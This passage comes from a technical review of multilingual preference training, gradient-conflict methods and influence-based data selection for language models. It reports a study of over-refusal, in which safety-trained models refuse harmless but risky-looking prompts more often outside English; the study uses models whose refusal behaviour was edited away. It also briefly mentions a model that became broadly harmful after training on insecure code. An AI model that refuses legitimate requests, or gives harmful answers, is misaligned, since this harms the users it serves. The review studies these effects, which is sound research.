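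They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Aya model in six of the languages, first on preferred answers and then with DPO. Safety data made up 15% of the training mixture. The table gives the percentage of answers after DPO that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Safety examples in training | Local harm | Global harm |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Local only | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Both | 10.6 | 12.9 |

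Training on local examples alone reduced local harm by 71.1% and global harm by 77.8% from the starting model. Training on both local and global examples reduced them by 59.7% and 64.3%. Data about one community's sensitivities therefore also reduced harms that everyone recognises, which is evidence against treating local examples as noise for other languages.

Without the DPO stage, however, local-only training had no such advantage on local harm (10.9%, against 10.5% for training on both kinds). Native speakers also judged 30.5% of the DPO model's answers harmful in a sample where GPT-4 flagged 14.4%. More importantly, local and global examples here teach much the same preference, which is not to help with harm, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when two communities want opposite answers.

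Language is only a rough guide to people's values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday prompts, some of which leaned towards traditional or secular values, or towards security or self-expression. In all five countries, choices varied widely on both dimensions. A single average gradient for French would therefore combine the differing preferences of French speakers, and the majority effect can operate within a language as well as between languages.

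Many of these preferences would never reach ConGrad's filter. Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 models, whose English answers matched only 41% of the human preference scores. When a model sampled four answers to a prompt, on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer with traditional values, and 30% contained one that emphasised security. ConGrad also builds its pairs from four answers by one model, so the model cannot learn a value from those pairs if none of the four answers expresses it. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised the shares for traditional values and security to 60% and 53%, so developers may be able to fix part of the problem by changing how they generate the pairs.

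People from the same culture agree much more on questions about that culture. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions on topics such as social norms and proverbs, and had native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese rate models' answers from 1 to 10. Krippendorff's alpha for the raters (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) was between 0.84 and 0.92. DPO on these ratings raised Gemma2-9B's score on Chinese culture from 6.49 to 6.90, while three general-purpose preference datasets lowered it to between 6.13 and 6.38. The general datasets raised its score on Arab culture, but by less than the native ratings did.

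Guo and colleagues also varied the culture in the training pairs while keeping the number of pairs fixed. Llama3.1-8B did worse on questions about the native culture when all the pairs concerned foreign cultures. Adding native pairs raised its score from 4.69 to 4.87 for Chinese culture and from 2.98 to 3.50 for Arab culture. Foreign pairs evidently can't replace native ones, but mixing the two worked best.

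### When alignment across languages erases local answers

The closest evidence for the worry about ConGrad comes from methods that make a model treat different languages more alike. In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) tested four such methods on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model in six languages. They measured accuracy on questions with the same answer everywhere and on questions whose answer depends on culture, such as the number to call in an emergency. They removed place names from the cultural questions, so the model had to infer the right culture from the language.

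All four methods improved average accuracy on the universal questions and lowered it on the cultural ones. One of them, CLO, adapts DPO by treating an answer in the language of the question as chosen and its counterpart in another language as rejected. It raised accuracy by 1.9% on universal questions and lowered it by 3.4% on cultural ones, the largest drop of the four.

CLO used English training data translated into the other languages. The content of that data could explain some of the loss, but probably not all of it, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same translations did the least cultural damage. Han and colleagues show that a gain in shared knowledge can come with a loss of local knowledge, but none of their methods filters pairs by gradient. ConGrad uses pairs that contrast two answers in the same language, so it may not cause the same loss.

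They also found that shared knowledge was easiest to influence in the model's middle layers and cultural knowledge in deeper ones. A filter could therefore compare gradients only in the middle layers, to avoid penalizing a pair for its effect on the deeper layers.

### Unequal costs of safety training

Even a preference that nearly everyone shares, such as avoiding harmful answers, can disadvantage some users more than others. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, August 2026) measured this by comparing four safety-trained models with versions whose weights had been edited to remove the tendency to refuse. The prompts were harmless but looked dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The "safety cost" for each language is how often a judge model found the edited version's answer more helpful.

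The table gives the average cost in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai minus the cost in English.

| Model | Difference from English, in points |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +10.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | -10.3 |

The abstract says that non-English users consistently pay more, but only two of the four models clearly fit this pattern. Yoon and colleagues attribute the Qwen3 result to safety mechanisms that fail to engage outside English. Their figures only weakly support this explanation, since Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of harmful prompts in English and to between 3.5% and 10.2% in the other five languages.

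The gap for the first two models is more robust. Comparing only answers of similar length reduced it to 13.3 and 8.0 points. On ordinary prompts it was 6.2 points for Gemma and about zero for Qwen2.5, so most of it is specific to prompts that look risky. "Cost" is slightly misleading, though. Gemma's figures average 17.5% in English and 36.8% in the other languages, so the judge still preferred the safety-trained model overall, but by a much smaller margin outside English.

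Yoon and colleagues measured outcomes but not gradients, and no model in their study used a gradient filter, so their results can't show whether conflict between languages caused the gap or whether a filter would narrow it. But their design would work well for testing ConGrad. Researchers could train two models that differ only in the filter, then compare their answers language by language.

### Tests that would separate the two readings

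No one seems to have published a test of whether gradient filtering removes local preferences. Li and colleagues didn't run one, and the other studies above didn't use gradient-filtered data.

The most direct test would be to have native speakers compare two models' answers to culture-specific prompts, with one model trained on ConGrad's selection and the other on a random half of the pairs. If ConGrad only concentrates training on preferences that languages share, its model should do at least as well as the other on these prompts. If it removes what speakers of one language want, its model should do better on general prompts but worse on cultural ones, especially in languages far from the consensus. CARE already has 150 test questions for each of Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, and ConGrad trained on the three corresponding languages.

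Native speakers could also check the discarded pairs. With 1,000 prompts and no more than one pair per prompt, ConGrad discards at most about 500 pairs a round, few enough to read by hand. The readers would record whether each label was right and whether the reason for the preference was specific to their culture, then do the same for the kept pairs. Many wrong labels among the discarded pairs would support the label-noise explanation of ConGrad's gain, while many correct labels with culture-specific reasons would mean that the Chinese dinner example is typical.

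A cheaper check, which needs no annotators, would use Global MMLU, a benchmark that Li and colleagues used. It labels its culturally sensitive questions, but they report only overall averages. Splitting their existing results by that label would show whether filtering had lowered accuracy on the culturally sensitive questions. This would test only knowledge, however, and a model that knows about a local custom can still describe a different one in its responses.

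## Changing the update instead of the data

ConGrad filters pairs partly because projecting every update requires a full gradient for each language at each step. Bucket-Level MOO (multi-objective optimisation), from June 2026, makes projecting every update practical. It treats each language's loss as a separate objective, keeps all the training data and resolves conflicts during each step. Hoang, Zhao and colleagues tested it in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* with three rules for combining gradients: MGDA, CAGrad and PCGrad, whose projection ConGrad also uses.

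### The shortest average and the best worst case

MGDA, the multiple gradient descent algorithm, dates from 2012, and *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) adapted it to deep networks. Of all the weighted averages of the languages' gradients, it uses the shortest:

$$d = \sum_t \alpha_t g_t, \qquad \alpha = \arg\min_{\alpha_t \ge 0,\ \sum_t \alpha_t = 1} \Big\| \sum_t \alpha_t g_t \Big\|^2 .$$

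This vector has an inner product of at least $\|d\|^2$ with every language's gradient. Unless $d$ is zero, a small enough step in the direction $-d$ therefore lowers every language's loss.

For the earlier languages A and B, with gradients $(3,0)$ and $(-0.6,0.8)$, the weights are 0.21 and 0.79, and both losses fall at the same rate. MGDA gives more weight to short gradients, even when the gradients don't conflict. If B's gradient were $(0.6,0.8)$, which doesn't conflict with A's, the shortest weighted average would be B's gradient alone, and A's would get no weight.

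CAGrad, short for conflict-averse gradient descent, stays close to the plain average gradient $g_0$. Within a fixed distance of $g_0$, it looks for the update that does most for whichever language benefits least:

$$d = \arg\max_{d}\ \min_t\ \langle g_t, d\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\| .$$

The constant $c$ sets the distance. With $c = 0$, CAGrad is plain averaging, and as $c$ grows very large it approaches MGDA. The search looks expensive for a model with billions of parameters, but *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* reduces it to finding one weight per language. The solution is

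$$d = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{g_w}{\|g_w\|},$$

where $g_w$ is the weighted average of the gradients that minimises $\langle g_w, g_0\rangle + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|g_w\|$.

The table applies each rule to A and B. The last two columns show how much each loss falls per unit of step size, to first order.

| Rule | Update | Fall in A's loss | Fall in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $(1.20, 0.40)$ | 3.60 | -0.40 |
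| PCGrad (averaged) | $(0.96, 1.12)$ | 2.88 | 0.32 |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.5$ | $(0.82, 0.91)$ | 2.46 | 0.23 |
| MGDA | $(0.14, 0.64)$ | 0.42 | 0.42 |

AdamW largely cancels the overall length of the update, so the ratio between the two columns matters more than their size.

### Why the gradients don't fit, and how buckets help

At two bytes per entry, one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB. Storing a separate gradient for each of eight languages takes 128 GB, not counting the model's weights and the optimiser's running averages. Distributed training systems such as DeepSpeed avoid storing even one full gradient on each GPU. They divide it into blocks called buckets, add up each bucket across GPUs as soon as it is ready, and leave each GPU with only its own share of the result.

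Hoang and colleagues resolve conflicts inside these buckets, just before the GPUs sum them. Each GPU handles one language. When a bucket is ready, the GPUs take turns sending out their version of it. Every GPU computes the inner product of each incoming gradient with its own, then discards the incoming one. The GPUs end up sharing a small table of inner products, one for each pair of languages.

That table is all the rules need. For MGDA, for example,

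$$\Big\|\sum_t \alpha_t g_t\Big\|^2 = \sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i \alpha_j \langle g_i, g_j\rangle .$$

PCGrad and CAGrad also produce a weighted sum of the languages' gradients, with weights that depend only on the inner products between those gradients. Each GPU multiplies its gradient by its language's weight, and the usual sum across GPUs gives the update.

For Qwen3-8B-Base, peak memory per GPU was 61.3 GB with the default buckets of 500 million entries, compared with 60.5 GB for ordinary training. Treating the whole model as one bucket raised the peak to 85.9 GB, even though it also exchanged one language's gradient at a time. Every GPU still receives every other language's gradient in pieces, so the method doesn't reduce traffic between GPUs. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B took 0.7 to 0.8 hours instead of 0.6.

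These figures weaken the memory argument for filtering, at least for developers who can give each language its own GPU.

### What the convergence results cover

A model is Pareto stationary if some weighted average of the languages' gradients is zero, so that no direction lowers every loss to first order. Every Pareto optimal model meets this condition, but a much worse model can too. For example, a model trained on two languages meets it whenever their gradients point in exactly opposite directions, however badly the model performs in both. *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024) notes that with non-convex losses, which neural networks have, a Pareto stationary point need not lie on the Pareto front, the set of best achievable trade-offs.

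MGDA can stop at any Pareto stationary point, whereas CAGrad with $c$ below 1 converges to a stationary point of the average loss, as plain averaging does under the same assumptions. This convergence result therefore doesn't guarantee a better final model than ordinary training. Any advantage has to come from the path taken during training or from reaching a better stationary point than plain averaging.

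Hoang and colleagues prove similar results for buckets. With small enough steps, bucket-level MGDA lowers every language's loss until the gradients can be made to cancel within each bucket, and bucket-level CAGrad lowers the average loss until its gradient is zero.

An earlier version of the paper claimed that cancelling within each bucket was a stricter condition than ordinary Pareto stationarity, so the method would stop only at better models. The revised version shows that the condition is looser, because each bucket can use its own weights. Suppose two languages have gradients $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,2)$, and each coordinate is its own bucket. Weights of 1/3 and 2/3 cancel the first coordinate, and weights of 2/3 and 1/3 cancel the second, so bucket-level MGDA stops. But a small descent step using the average gradient, $(0.5,0.5)$, would still lower both losses. Exact cancellation in every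 bucket is unlikely when buckets hold hundreds of millions of parameters, but the theorem is no longer a reason to prefer buckets over the whole model.

The proofs assume exact gradients and plain descent steps. They don't cover PCGrad, the noise from small batches or AdamW's rescaling, all of which the experiments involve. Noise is a particular problem for MGDA because it computes its weights from the same noisy gradients it applies them to, so the errors don't average out over steps. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) proposes a correction, and *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) cites a demonstration that MGDA can fail to converge with stochastic gradients. If the batches of 128 examples were split evenly across the eight languages, each language's gradient came from only 16 examples.

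### Results on four models

The main training set has 1,630 English examples, most of them conversations and the rest reasoning problems. Hoang and colleagues translated them with Gemini 2.0 Flash so they could train in eight languages: English, Chinese, Italian, Arabic, Korean, Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. They also tested on German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Portuguese, which weren't in the fine-tuning data. Their stronger baseline, balanced training, gives the languages equal weight and equal representation in every step. The table shows average benchmark scores.

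| Model and test languages | Before training | Standard | Balanced | MGDA | CAGrad | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, eight seen | 38.8 | 44.0 | 45.3 | 46.8 | 46.2 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, five unseen | 44.3 | 50.7 | 51.3 | 52.8 | 52.4 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, eight seen | 43.5 | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 47.3 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, five unseen | 50.1 | 51.8 | 52.6 | 54.2 | 54.3 | 54.1 |
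| Qwen3-4B-Base, eight seen | 63.4 | 62.0 | 62.2 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, five unseen | 71.2 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, eight seen | 68.4 | 67.6 | 68.1 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, five unseen | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.4 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 74.3 |

All three rules beat balanced training on every model, by 0.8 to 1.8 points on the seen languages and 0.9 to 2.7 on the unseen ones. Much of the gain for Qwen3 comes from avoiding damage, since balanced training left both Qwen3 models below their starting scores. With the default buckets, all three rules still left Qwen3-4B-Base below its starting score on the unseen languages.

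The gains are uneven across languages. Indonesian accounts for about four fifths of CAGrad's total gain over balanced training on Llama-3-8B. In Swahili, where all four models score lowest or nearly lowest, MGDA scored 0.5 to 2.8 points below balanced training on every model. This is surprising because MGDA is designed to lower every language's loss. One possible reason is that a language the model knows poorly tends to have long gradients, which MGDA weights least.

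In a separate experiment, the models learned to translate between English and Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai and Tamil. The best rule for each model beat standard fine-tuning by 3.1 to 4.3 points into English and 0.9 to 1.6 points out of it. This is the opposite of what we might expect from removing conflict, since the Gradient Vaccine study found that gradients were less similar when translating out of English. For Qwen3, forgetting is a more plausible explanation. Standard fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's score into English from 85.4 to 83.4, while MGDA raised it to 86.7.

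### Conflict and gains don't line up

The cosines described earlier were often negative in Llama-3-8B and mostly positive in Qwen3-8B-Base. Hoang and colleagues attribute this difference to Qwen3's stronger multilingual ability before fine-tuning.

If the gains came from removing conflict, Llama-3-8B should have gained more. Averaged over the three rules, it gained 1.3 points over balanced training and Qwen3-8B-Base gained 1.2, on both the seen and the unseen languages. Two models with very different starting scores are a weak test, but PCGrad's result on Qwen3-8B-Base is also hard to explain. PCGrad changes nothing when two gradients agree, so with mostly positive cosines it should behave much like balanced training. It still gained 1.1 points on the seen languages. (A positive mean can hide some conflicting pairs, so PCGrad wasn't necessarily idle.)

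The size of the buckets matters even less. When Hoang and colleagues varied the buckets from single layers to the whole model, scores changed by at most 1.3 points, with no consistent pattern. Small buckets beat a single model-wide decision by 0.3 to 0.5 points on Qwen3-4B-Base and made no clear difference on Qwen3-8B-Base. Conflicts concentrate in early and late layers, which was the reason for resolving them locally, so a model-wide rule should have missed some of them and a per-layer rule should have done best.

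One possible reason is that agreement in the middle layers is rarely large enough to hide a conflict elsewhere, so local and global rules would make similar decisions. Localised conflicts may also do little harm, because AdamW and later steps can correct for them. Or the benefit may come from something the rules share at any bucket size, such as weighting the languages unequally or adding randomness that reduces overfitting. The paper's results don't show which explanation is right, though the last is close to what critics of such methods proposed in 2022.

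Hoang and colleagues also found that their rules made the model's internal representations of different languages easier to tell apart, mainly in early and late layers. They call this an association, not a cause. They compared against standard fine-tuning, and balanced training alone had already raised scores by 1.3 to 1.4 points on the two Llama models.

### Preference training is still open

All these experiments use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given responses and sees no rejected ones. Hoang and colleagues leave preference training to future work. The bucket procedure doesn't depend on the loss, so it could run on DPO gradients, but their results don't show whether it would help.

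The closest evidence comes from training on several kinds of preference at once, such as helpfulness and safety. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) adapts MGDA to DPO for this purpose. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, give each objective its own DPO loss and combine the gradients with a modified CAGrad. They argue that ordinary CAGrad can overcorrect in language models, because gradients in so many dimensions are noisy and the correction can shift the update too far towards an objective the developer gave less weight. Their version caps each objective's weight in the correction at the weight the developer chose.

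Chen and colleagues report better trade-offs than existing multi-objective methods on summarisation and safety tasks with Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. None of their objectives was a language, but their warning could still apply to multilingual DPO, because gradients from single preference pairs are noisy too, as Rao and Rachuri's image study showed.

### The case for plain averaging

The simplest alternative to all these rules is to minimise a weighted sum of the losses with weights chosen in advance. If the losses are convex, every point on the Pareto front minimises this sum for some choice of weights, so no rule can do better than well-chosen weights after full training. Neural network losses aren't convex, and *AutoScale* (2025) notes that fixed weights can miss the non-convex parts of the front. Two studies from 2022 tested whether this matters in practice.

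In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained small models to translate from English into French and one other language (Chinese, German or Romanian). They chose small models to increase interference and so favour the specialised methods. For each pair of target languages, they trained 54 models with plain weighting, one for each combination of nine language mixtures and six learning rates. They also tuned the learning rate for MGDA, PCGrad and the other specialised methods, and gave every method the same batch size and number of steps.

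None of the specialised methods improved on the trade-offs plain weighting could reach. In most runs, their language weights barely changed during training, so the methods acted much like fixed weighting. With French and Romanian, fixed weights near 0.7 and 0.3 gave the best results on held-out text in both languages. The specialised methods weighted the two languages nearly equally and did worse.

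Xin and colleagues also showed how easily poor tuning can produce an apparent gain. They simulated studies that tried only three learning rates each. The standard deviation of the best result was six to seven times as large across choices of those three rates as across random seeds. Repeating a comparison with several seeds therefore doesn't make it fair if the chosen learning rate happens to suit one method better.

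Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) used tuned regularisation as their main control in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*. On image tasks, they tuned regularisers such as weight decay for each method, ran each method several times, chose the stopping point on validation data and reported results on separate test data. They also ran the robot benchmark on which PCGrad had originally beaten shared training. With a larger store of past experience and better reward scaling, plain averaging matched PCGrad on 10 tasks and wasn't significantly worse on 50. On the 50 tasks, a run took about 15 hours with plain averaging and more than a week with PCGrad.

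Kurin and colleagues argue that the specialised methods work partly as regularisers. MGDA and PCGrad can stop before they minimise the average loss, much like stopping training early. With more than two tasks, PCGrad also amounts to reweighting the losses partly at random at every step, because it applies its projections in random order. In one image experiment with all other regularisation removed, the specialised methods overfitted later than plain averaging, but stopping plain averaging early gave comparable accuracy.

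Kurin and colleagues found that equal weights were enough once they had tuned the regularisation, but Xin and colleagues found that the choice of weights mattered a great deal on some tasks.

### Which controls the 2026 experiments meet

Random variation probably doesn't explain the gains of Bucket-Level MOO. On the seen languages, the 18 combinations of rule and bucket size on Qwen3-4B-Base scored between 63.1 and 64.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, while balanced training scored 62.2. That spread can't rule out a poorly tuned baseline, though, because all the runs used the same settings.

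| Control | Bucket-Level MOO experiments |
|---|---|
| Same share of each language in every step | Yes, in the balanced baseline |
| Learning rate tuned for each method | No, one rate per model family |
| Fixed language weights tuned | No, equal weights only |
| Regularisation tuned for each method | No, one weight decay per model family |
| Stopping point chosen on held-out data | No, the final model after three epochs |

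The fixed learning rate is the most serious weakness. Training made the Qwen3 models worse on average. On the unseen languages, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 71.2 before training, about three points above balanced training and slightly above all three rules with the default buckets. These results suggest that with a lower rate or fewer epochs, balanced training might have kept more of the original ability and closed some of the gap. This explanation is weaker for the Llama models, which improved under every method.

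The 2022 studies don't settle the question either, because their translation and image models were small by current standards, and the translation models were trained from scratch for hundreds of thousands of steps. The argument for fixed weights is strongest at convergence, and three epochs of fine-tuning a large pretrained model end well before that point.

Tuning fixed weights is also much harder with eight languages than with two. If weights vary in steps of five percentage points and each language gets at least 5%, there are 19 possible mixtures for two languages and 50,388 for eight. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that their own grid search takes too much compute for general use. A rule that finds good weights in a single run could therefore be useful even if some fixed set would work equally well.

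Testing this would take only one more training run, because Bucket-Level MOO already computes a weight for each language at every step. Averaging these weights over a finished run and using them as fixed weights in a second run would show whether the step-by-step adjustments matter. If the second run performed as well as the first, conflict resolution would have helped mainly by finding good weights.

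### What this means for filtering

Part of the objection also applies to ConGrad. Its consensus gradient comes from the same projection, which gives a weighted sum of the languages' average gradients. If well-chosen fixed weights can replace PCGrad in training, they may also replace it when scoring pairs. The simplest check would be to score pairs against the unweighted sum of the average gradients, without projection. If the trained model did equally well, ConGrad's gain would not come from resolving conflicts between languages.

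A filter can remove a mislabelled German pair and keep the rest, while changing the weight of German affects every German pair equally. Xin and colleagues explain the differences between specialised methods by a shift in training towards some languages. That can't explain ConGrad's gain, because ConGrad keeps the same share of each language's pairs.

ConGrad selects pairs whose gradients agree in direction, so their average gradient is likely to be larger and steadier than the average over all pairs. AdamW corrects for a constant difference in size, but steadier gradients still produce larger steps because they cancel less in its running averages. The filtered run may therefore behave like a run with a higher learning rate, and training on a random half of the pairs doesn't control for this. Unfiltered training and the reward-margin filter would each need their own tuned learning rate before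 the remaining gap could be attributed to ConGrad's selection.

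## Scoring examples by their effect on a target set

ConGrad compares each preference pair with a consensus gradient from the model's own training data. Most other gradient-based selection methods compare each example with a target set, a small collection of examples of what the developer wants the model to do well. The comparison gives an influence score, which estimates how much training on the example would lower the loss on the target set. LESS, the best-known method of this kind, selects instruction data rather than preference pairs, so each prompt has one good response. But a target set can contain examples in any language, so influence scores are another way to decide which multilingual data to keep.

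### How LESS computes an influence score

In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) apply the first-order estimate used for gradient conflict to a training example and a target example. They treat the training example as worth using if the inner product of the two gradients is large and positive. Earlier researchers had used the same quantity to find mislabelled data.

The gradients change as the model trains, and how they change depends on the training data, which hasn't been selected yet. LESS therefore starts with a warm-up run that trains the model on a random 5% of the data for four epochs and saves a checkpoint after each epoch. It then scores every example at all four checkpoints.

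Two steps make the gradients small enough to store. The warm-up uses LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices, so a gradient for Llama-2-7B has fewer than 2% as many entries as the model has parameters. A random projection, like the one in ConGrad's preprint, then reduces each gradient to 8,192 numbers. For two unrelated gradients, the projection adds an error of about $1/\sqrt{8192}$, or 0.011, to the cosine. This error is negligible for a cosine of 0.2, but it is larger than the average cosine of 0.006 that Rao and Rachuri measured between single image-generation pairs.

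Unlike ConGrad, LESS also corrects for Adam's rescaling, which can change the sign of an inner product. It replaces the gradient of a training example $z$ with the step $\Gamma(z)$ that Adam would take on it, using the running averages from the warm-up.

The loss on an instruction example is an average over the tokens of the response, and short responses tend to have long gradients. When Xia and colleagues ranked examples by the plain inner product, the ranking favoured short ones and the trained models were markedly worse. They therefore use the cosine. The score of example $z$ for target task $j$ adds up the cosines over the checkpoints, each weighted by the average learning rate $\bar\eta_i$ of its epoch:

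$$I_j(z) = \sum_i \bar\eta_i \cos\big(\bar g_j(\theta_i),\, \Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big).$$

Here $\bar g_j(\theta_i)$ is the average gradient of the target examples for task $j$ at checkpoint $i$. If there are several tasks, LESS gives each training example its highest score on any of them and keeps the top 5% of the data.

Xia and colleagues applied this to a pool of about 270,000 examples and report that training on the selected 5% often produced a better model than training on the whole pool. One of their targets was TydiQA, a question-answering benchmark in nine languages, where they treated each language as a separate task with one target example. Because the method takes the maximum score across tasks, it can select an example that helps one language a great deal even if it hurts the other eight, which a filter against conflict is meant to prevent.

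### Who chooses the reference, and what it costs

With LESS, the developer chooses the reference by choosing the target examples. ConGrad's consensus is set indirectly by the training prompts, the mix of languages and the model's ratings of its own responses. If the model systematically prefers the wrong kind of answer, its preference pairs will tend to agree with a consensus built on the same mistake, whereas a target set labelled by people would not share that error.

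A target set can also protect preferences that only one language community holds. In the earlier example with three similar languages and one distinct language, the distinct language's pair about a local custom had a gradient of $(-1,0,0)$ and scored -0.24 against the consensus. If speakers of that language supplied a target set with the gradient $(-2,1,0)$, the pair would score 0.89. But someone has to write and label the target examples, and the set won't protect customs they leave out.

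The two references also differ in how much computation they require. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) puts the computation for LESS-style scoring at $3TNF$ for $N$ examples and $T$ checkpoints, where $F$ is the computation needed to run the model once on an example. Training for one epoch takes about $3NF$, so scoring at four checkpoints takes roughly as much computation as training on the whole pool for four epochs. A developer with a single target would save no computation by selecting data this way, although the resulting model might be better. The savings come from reusing the stored gradients for new targets and from using a small model to select data for a larger one.

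ConGrad computes only one gradient for each new pair, but it can't reuse that gradient because the model generates new pairs every round.

### Balancing several targets

Taking the maximum over tasks assumes that scores are comparable across tasks, but Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that they are not in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*. They used LESS to select training data for Llama-3-8B from UltraInteract, a reasoning dataset. The targets were seven benchmarks, each represented by the same number of examples. Training examples scored much higher on average for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, than for a test of logical reasoning, even though UltraInteract contains mostly reasoning problems. LESS therefore picked many examples for their effect on MMLU. Even so, with 10% of the data, the model scored 64.7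 on MMLU, compared with 64.9 after random selection.

Their own method, BIDS, makes two changes. It puts the scores on one scale by subtracting, for each target example $j$, the mean $\mu_j$ of all the training examples' scores $A_{ij}$ and dividing by their standard deviation $\sigma_j$:

$$A_{ij}^{\text{norm}} = \frac{A_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

BIDS then selects training examples one at a time. At each step, it adds the remaining example whose score on any single target example most exceeds the average score of the already selected examples on that same target. If the selected examples do little for a task, the next one is likely to help that task.

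The table shows the average over the seven benchmarks.

| Share of the data | Random | LESS | BIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43.4 | 43.9 | 44.6 |
| 10% | 44.9 | 44.4 | 46.0 |
| 15% | 45.7 | 45.2 | 46.1 |

BIDS leads at every size, but much of its lead over random selection comes from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. With 10% of the data, IFEval accounts for about two thirds of the lead. With 15%, BIDS does slightly worse than random selection on the other six benchmarks taken together. The claim that 15% of the data can beat the full dataset also calls for caution, since the averages were 47.1 for the 15% subset and 46.9 for the full dataset.

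The same imbalance could arise between languages. If the target gradient for Spanish had higher cosines with most of the data than the one for Korean, selecting by the maximum score would mostly pick examples that help Spanish. ConGrad's quotas don't address this, because they fix how many pairs *in* each language are kept, not how much each language benefits. The BIDS normalisation would put Spanish and Korean on the same scale, but it would also hide harm to a whole language. If every example hurt Korean, the least harmful ones would still get positive scores.

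*ICONS* (Wu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) avoids comparing scores between tasks by ranking all the training examples separately for each task. To keep 20% of the data, it gives an example one vote for every task in which it ranks in the top 20%, then keeps the examples with the most votes. A task whose scores are all high therefore contributes no more votes than any other task.

A small example shows how much voting can differ from scoring against a summed gradient. Suppose tasks A, B and C have the target gradients $(3,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. These gradients don't conflict, so PCGrad would leave them unchanged, and their consensus would be the sum $(3,1,1)$. The developer wants to keep two of four training examples, so each task votes for its top two.

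| Example | Cosine with A | Cosine with B | Cosine with C | Cosine with the summed gradient | Votes | Sum of the three cosines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 0.86 | -0.43 | -0.29 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 3 | -0.29 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | -0.43 | 0.86 | 0.29 | -0.04 | 2 | 0.71 |

The summed gradient selects examples 1 and 2, and the vote selects 3 and 4. Task A's long gradient dominates the sum, so example 2 is selected even though it hurts B and C. The vote doesn't account for harm or the size of an effect. It drops example 1, the only one that helps every task, and keeps two that hurt A.

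Adding the three cosines selects examples 1 and 3, which together help all three tasks. The problem with the summed gradient in this example was mostly the length of A's gradient, and giving the tasks' gradients equal length fixed it. ConGrad could do the same by scaling each language's average gradient to length 1 before running PCGrad. Wu and colleagues would object that cosines are not comparable between tasks either, and Dai and colleagues found the same.

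Voting worked well on image-and-text data. On the LLaVA-665K dataset, models trained on the 20% of examples that ICONS selected kept 98.6% of full-data performance, compared with 95.8% for a random 20%. On two other datasets, they kept 98.8% and 99.8%, compared with 95.4% and 91.6% for random selection.

### How quickly gradients go out of date

ConGrad's reference is always one training round out of date. Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, tested how well stored gradients substitute for fresh ones after a similar interval. They stored the gradients of 10,000 training examples during a LESS warm-up. Forty steps later, they scored the examples by comparing the stored gradients with fresh target gradients, then repeated the scoring with all gradients recomputed.

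The two rankings were nearly the same, with rank correlations between 0.952 and 0.991 in seven settings. The top 10% changed more, and ranking by the old gradients left out 10% to 22% of the examples that belonged there. In one run, the old ranking included 86% of the correct top 10% after 40 steps and 69% after 240. Gradients from early in the warm-up became outdated faster.

This is encouraging for ConGrad because its rounds are short. On Llama, a round seems to take about 49 steps without filtering and half as many with it. ConGrad also keeps half of the pairs rather than a tenth, so it depends less on the exact ranking of the top pairs. But the evidence is indirect, because Su and colleagues used old training gradients with a fresh target, and ConGrad does the reverse. ConGrad also computes its reference from different pairs than those it scores, and the first rounds of preference training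 may resemble the early, unstable part of a warm-up.

Su and colleagues point out that refreshing target gradients takes little compute because a target set is small. ConGrad could also refresh its reference by recomputing the languages' average gradients at the end of a round, on the pairs it has just trained on. This would require about half as many gradients as scoring the next round's pairs.

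Larger changes to a model can greatly alter how two sets of gradients relate. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, studied a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model that gave harmful answers on unrelated topics after training on insecure code. They compared pairs of one insecure and one secure code example. The insecure example's gradient was closer to those of the harmful answers in 86.5% of pairs in the trained model, but in only 43.1%, slightly below chance, in the same model before that training. A reference gradient therefore describes one state of a model, and a consensus from the seed model might be a poor guide after several rounds.

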